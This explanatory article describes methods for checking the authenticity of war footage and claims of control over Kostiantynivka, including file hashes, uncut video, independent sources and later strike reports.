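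An army may have good reasons not to publish the original, which could reveal a route, a position or a soldier's face. The Skelia regiment said it could not disclose details of its operation. It could instead give the file privately to an outside laboratory. It could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters even one pixel. Releasing the file months later would prove that nobody had changed it since the hash appeared, but not that the footage was real to begin with.

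Longer uncut footage is harder to fake than a few seconds of flag-waving. If the camera followed the soldiers from the street, through the House of Culture and up to the window, an AI generator would have to keep every doorway, uniform and shadow consistent. Viewers could also compare both the outside and the inside with the real building. Jump cuts in either army's videos remove the visible link between the two.

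Videos from several sources are stronger evidence if the sources are independent. After Putin announced the capture of Kostiantynivka, soldiers from different Ukrainian brigades recorded addresses at different places in the city, according to the Belarusian outlet Nasha Niva. They were responding to Putin's statement, so the recordings, if genuine, were made after it. If one brigade's video proved fake, that would not discredit the others. But the brigades all belong to the same army, and footage from the Russian side would be stronger evidence. The Russian pro-war blogger Romanov offered something similar in a written comment, "Konstantinovka = Kupyansk". He was comparing the city with one whose capture commanders had reported to Putin more than once while Ukrainian troops were still there.

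Armies also reveal enemy positions when they publish footage of their own attacks. Russian troops had earlier advanced in Muravka, a village in Donetsk Oblast. In its 20 July assessment, ISW treated Russian footage of shelling in the centre of the village as a sign that Ukrainian soldiers were there. The unit that filmed the shelling wanted to show a successful strike rather than confirm a Ukrainian claim, so it had little reason to invent the target's location.

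Events in the following days can test the claim of control, even if the video remains in doubt. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, July 29, 2026* (2026) cites a Ukrainian drone commander who said that glide bomb strikes on Kostiantynivka were the main form of Russian success in the area. An army does not normally bomb districts that its own infantry firmly holds. The commander's account is therefore hard to reconcile with the full control that Russia had announced on 3 July, though it does not show that Ukraine had full control either.

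If the two captured soldiers return in a prisoner exchange, a journalist could also ask them separately where they stood, who held the camera, what they said and when Russian troops arrived. They might not speak freely if they are still serving under the regiment that sent them, so their answers would be most useful alongside the original recording.
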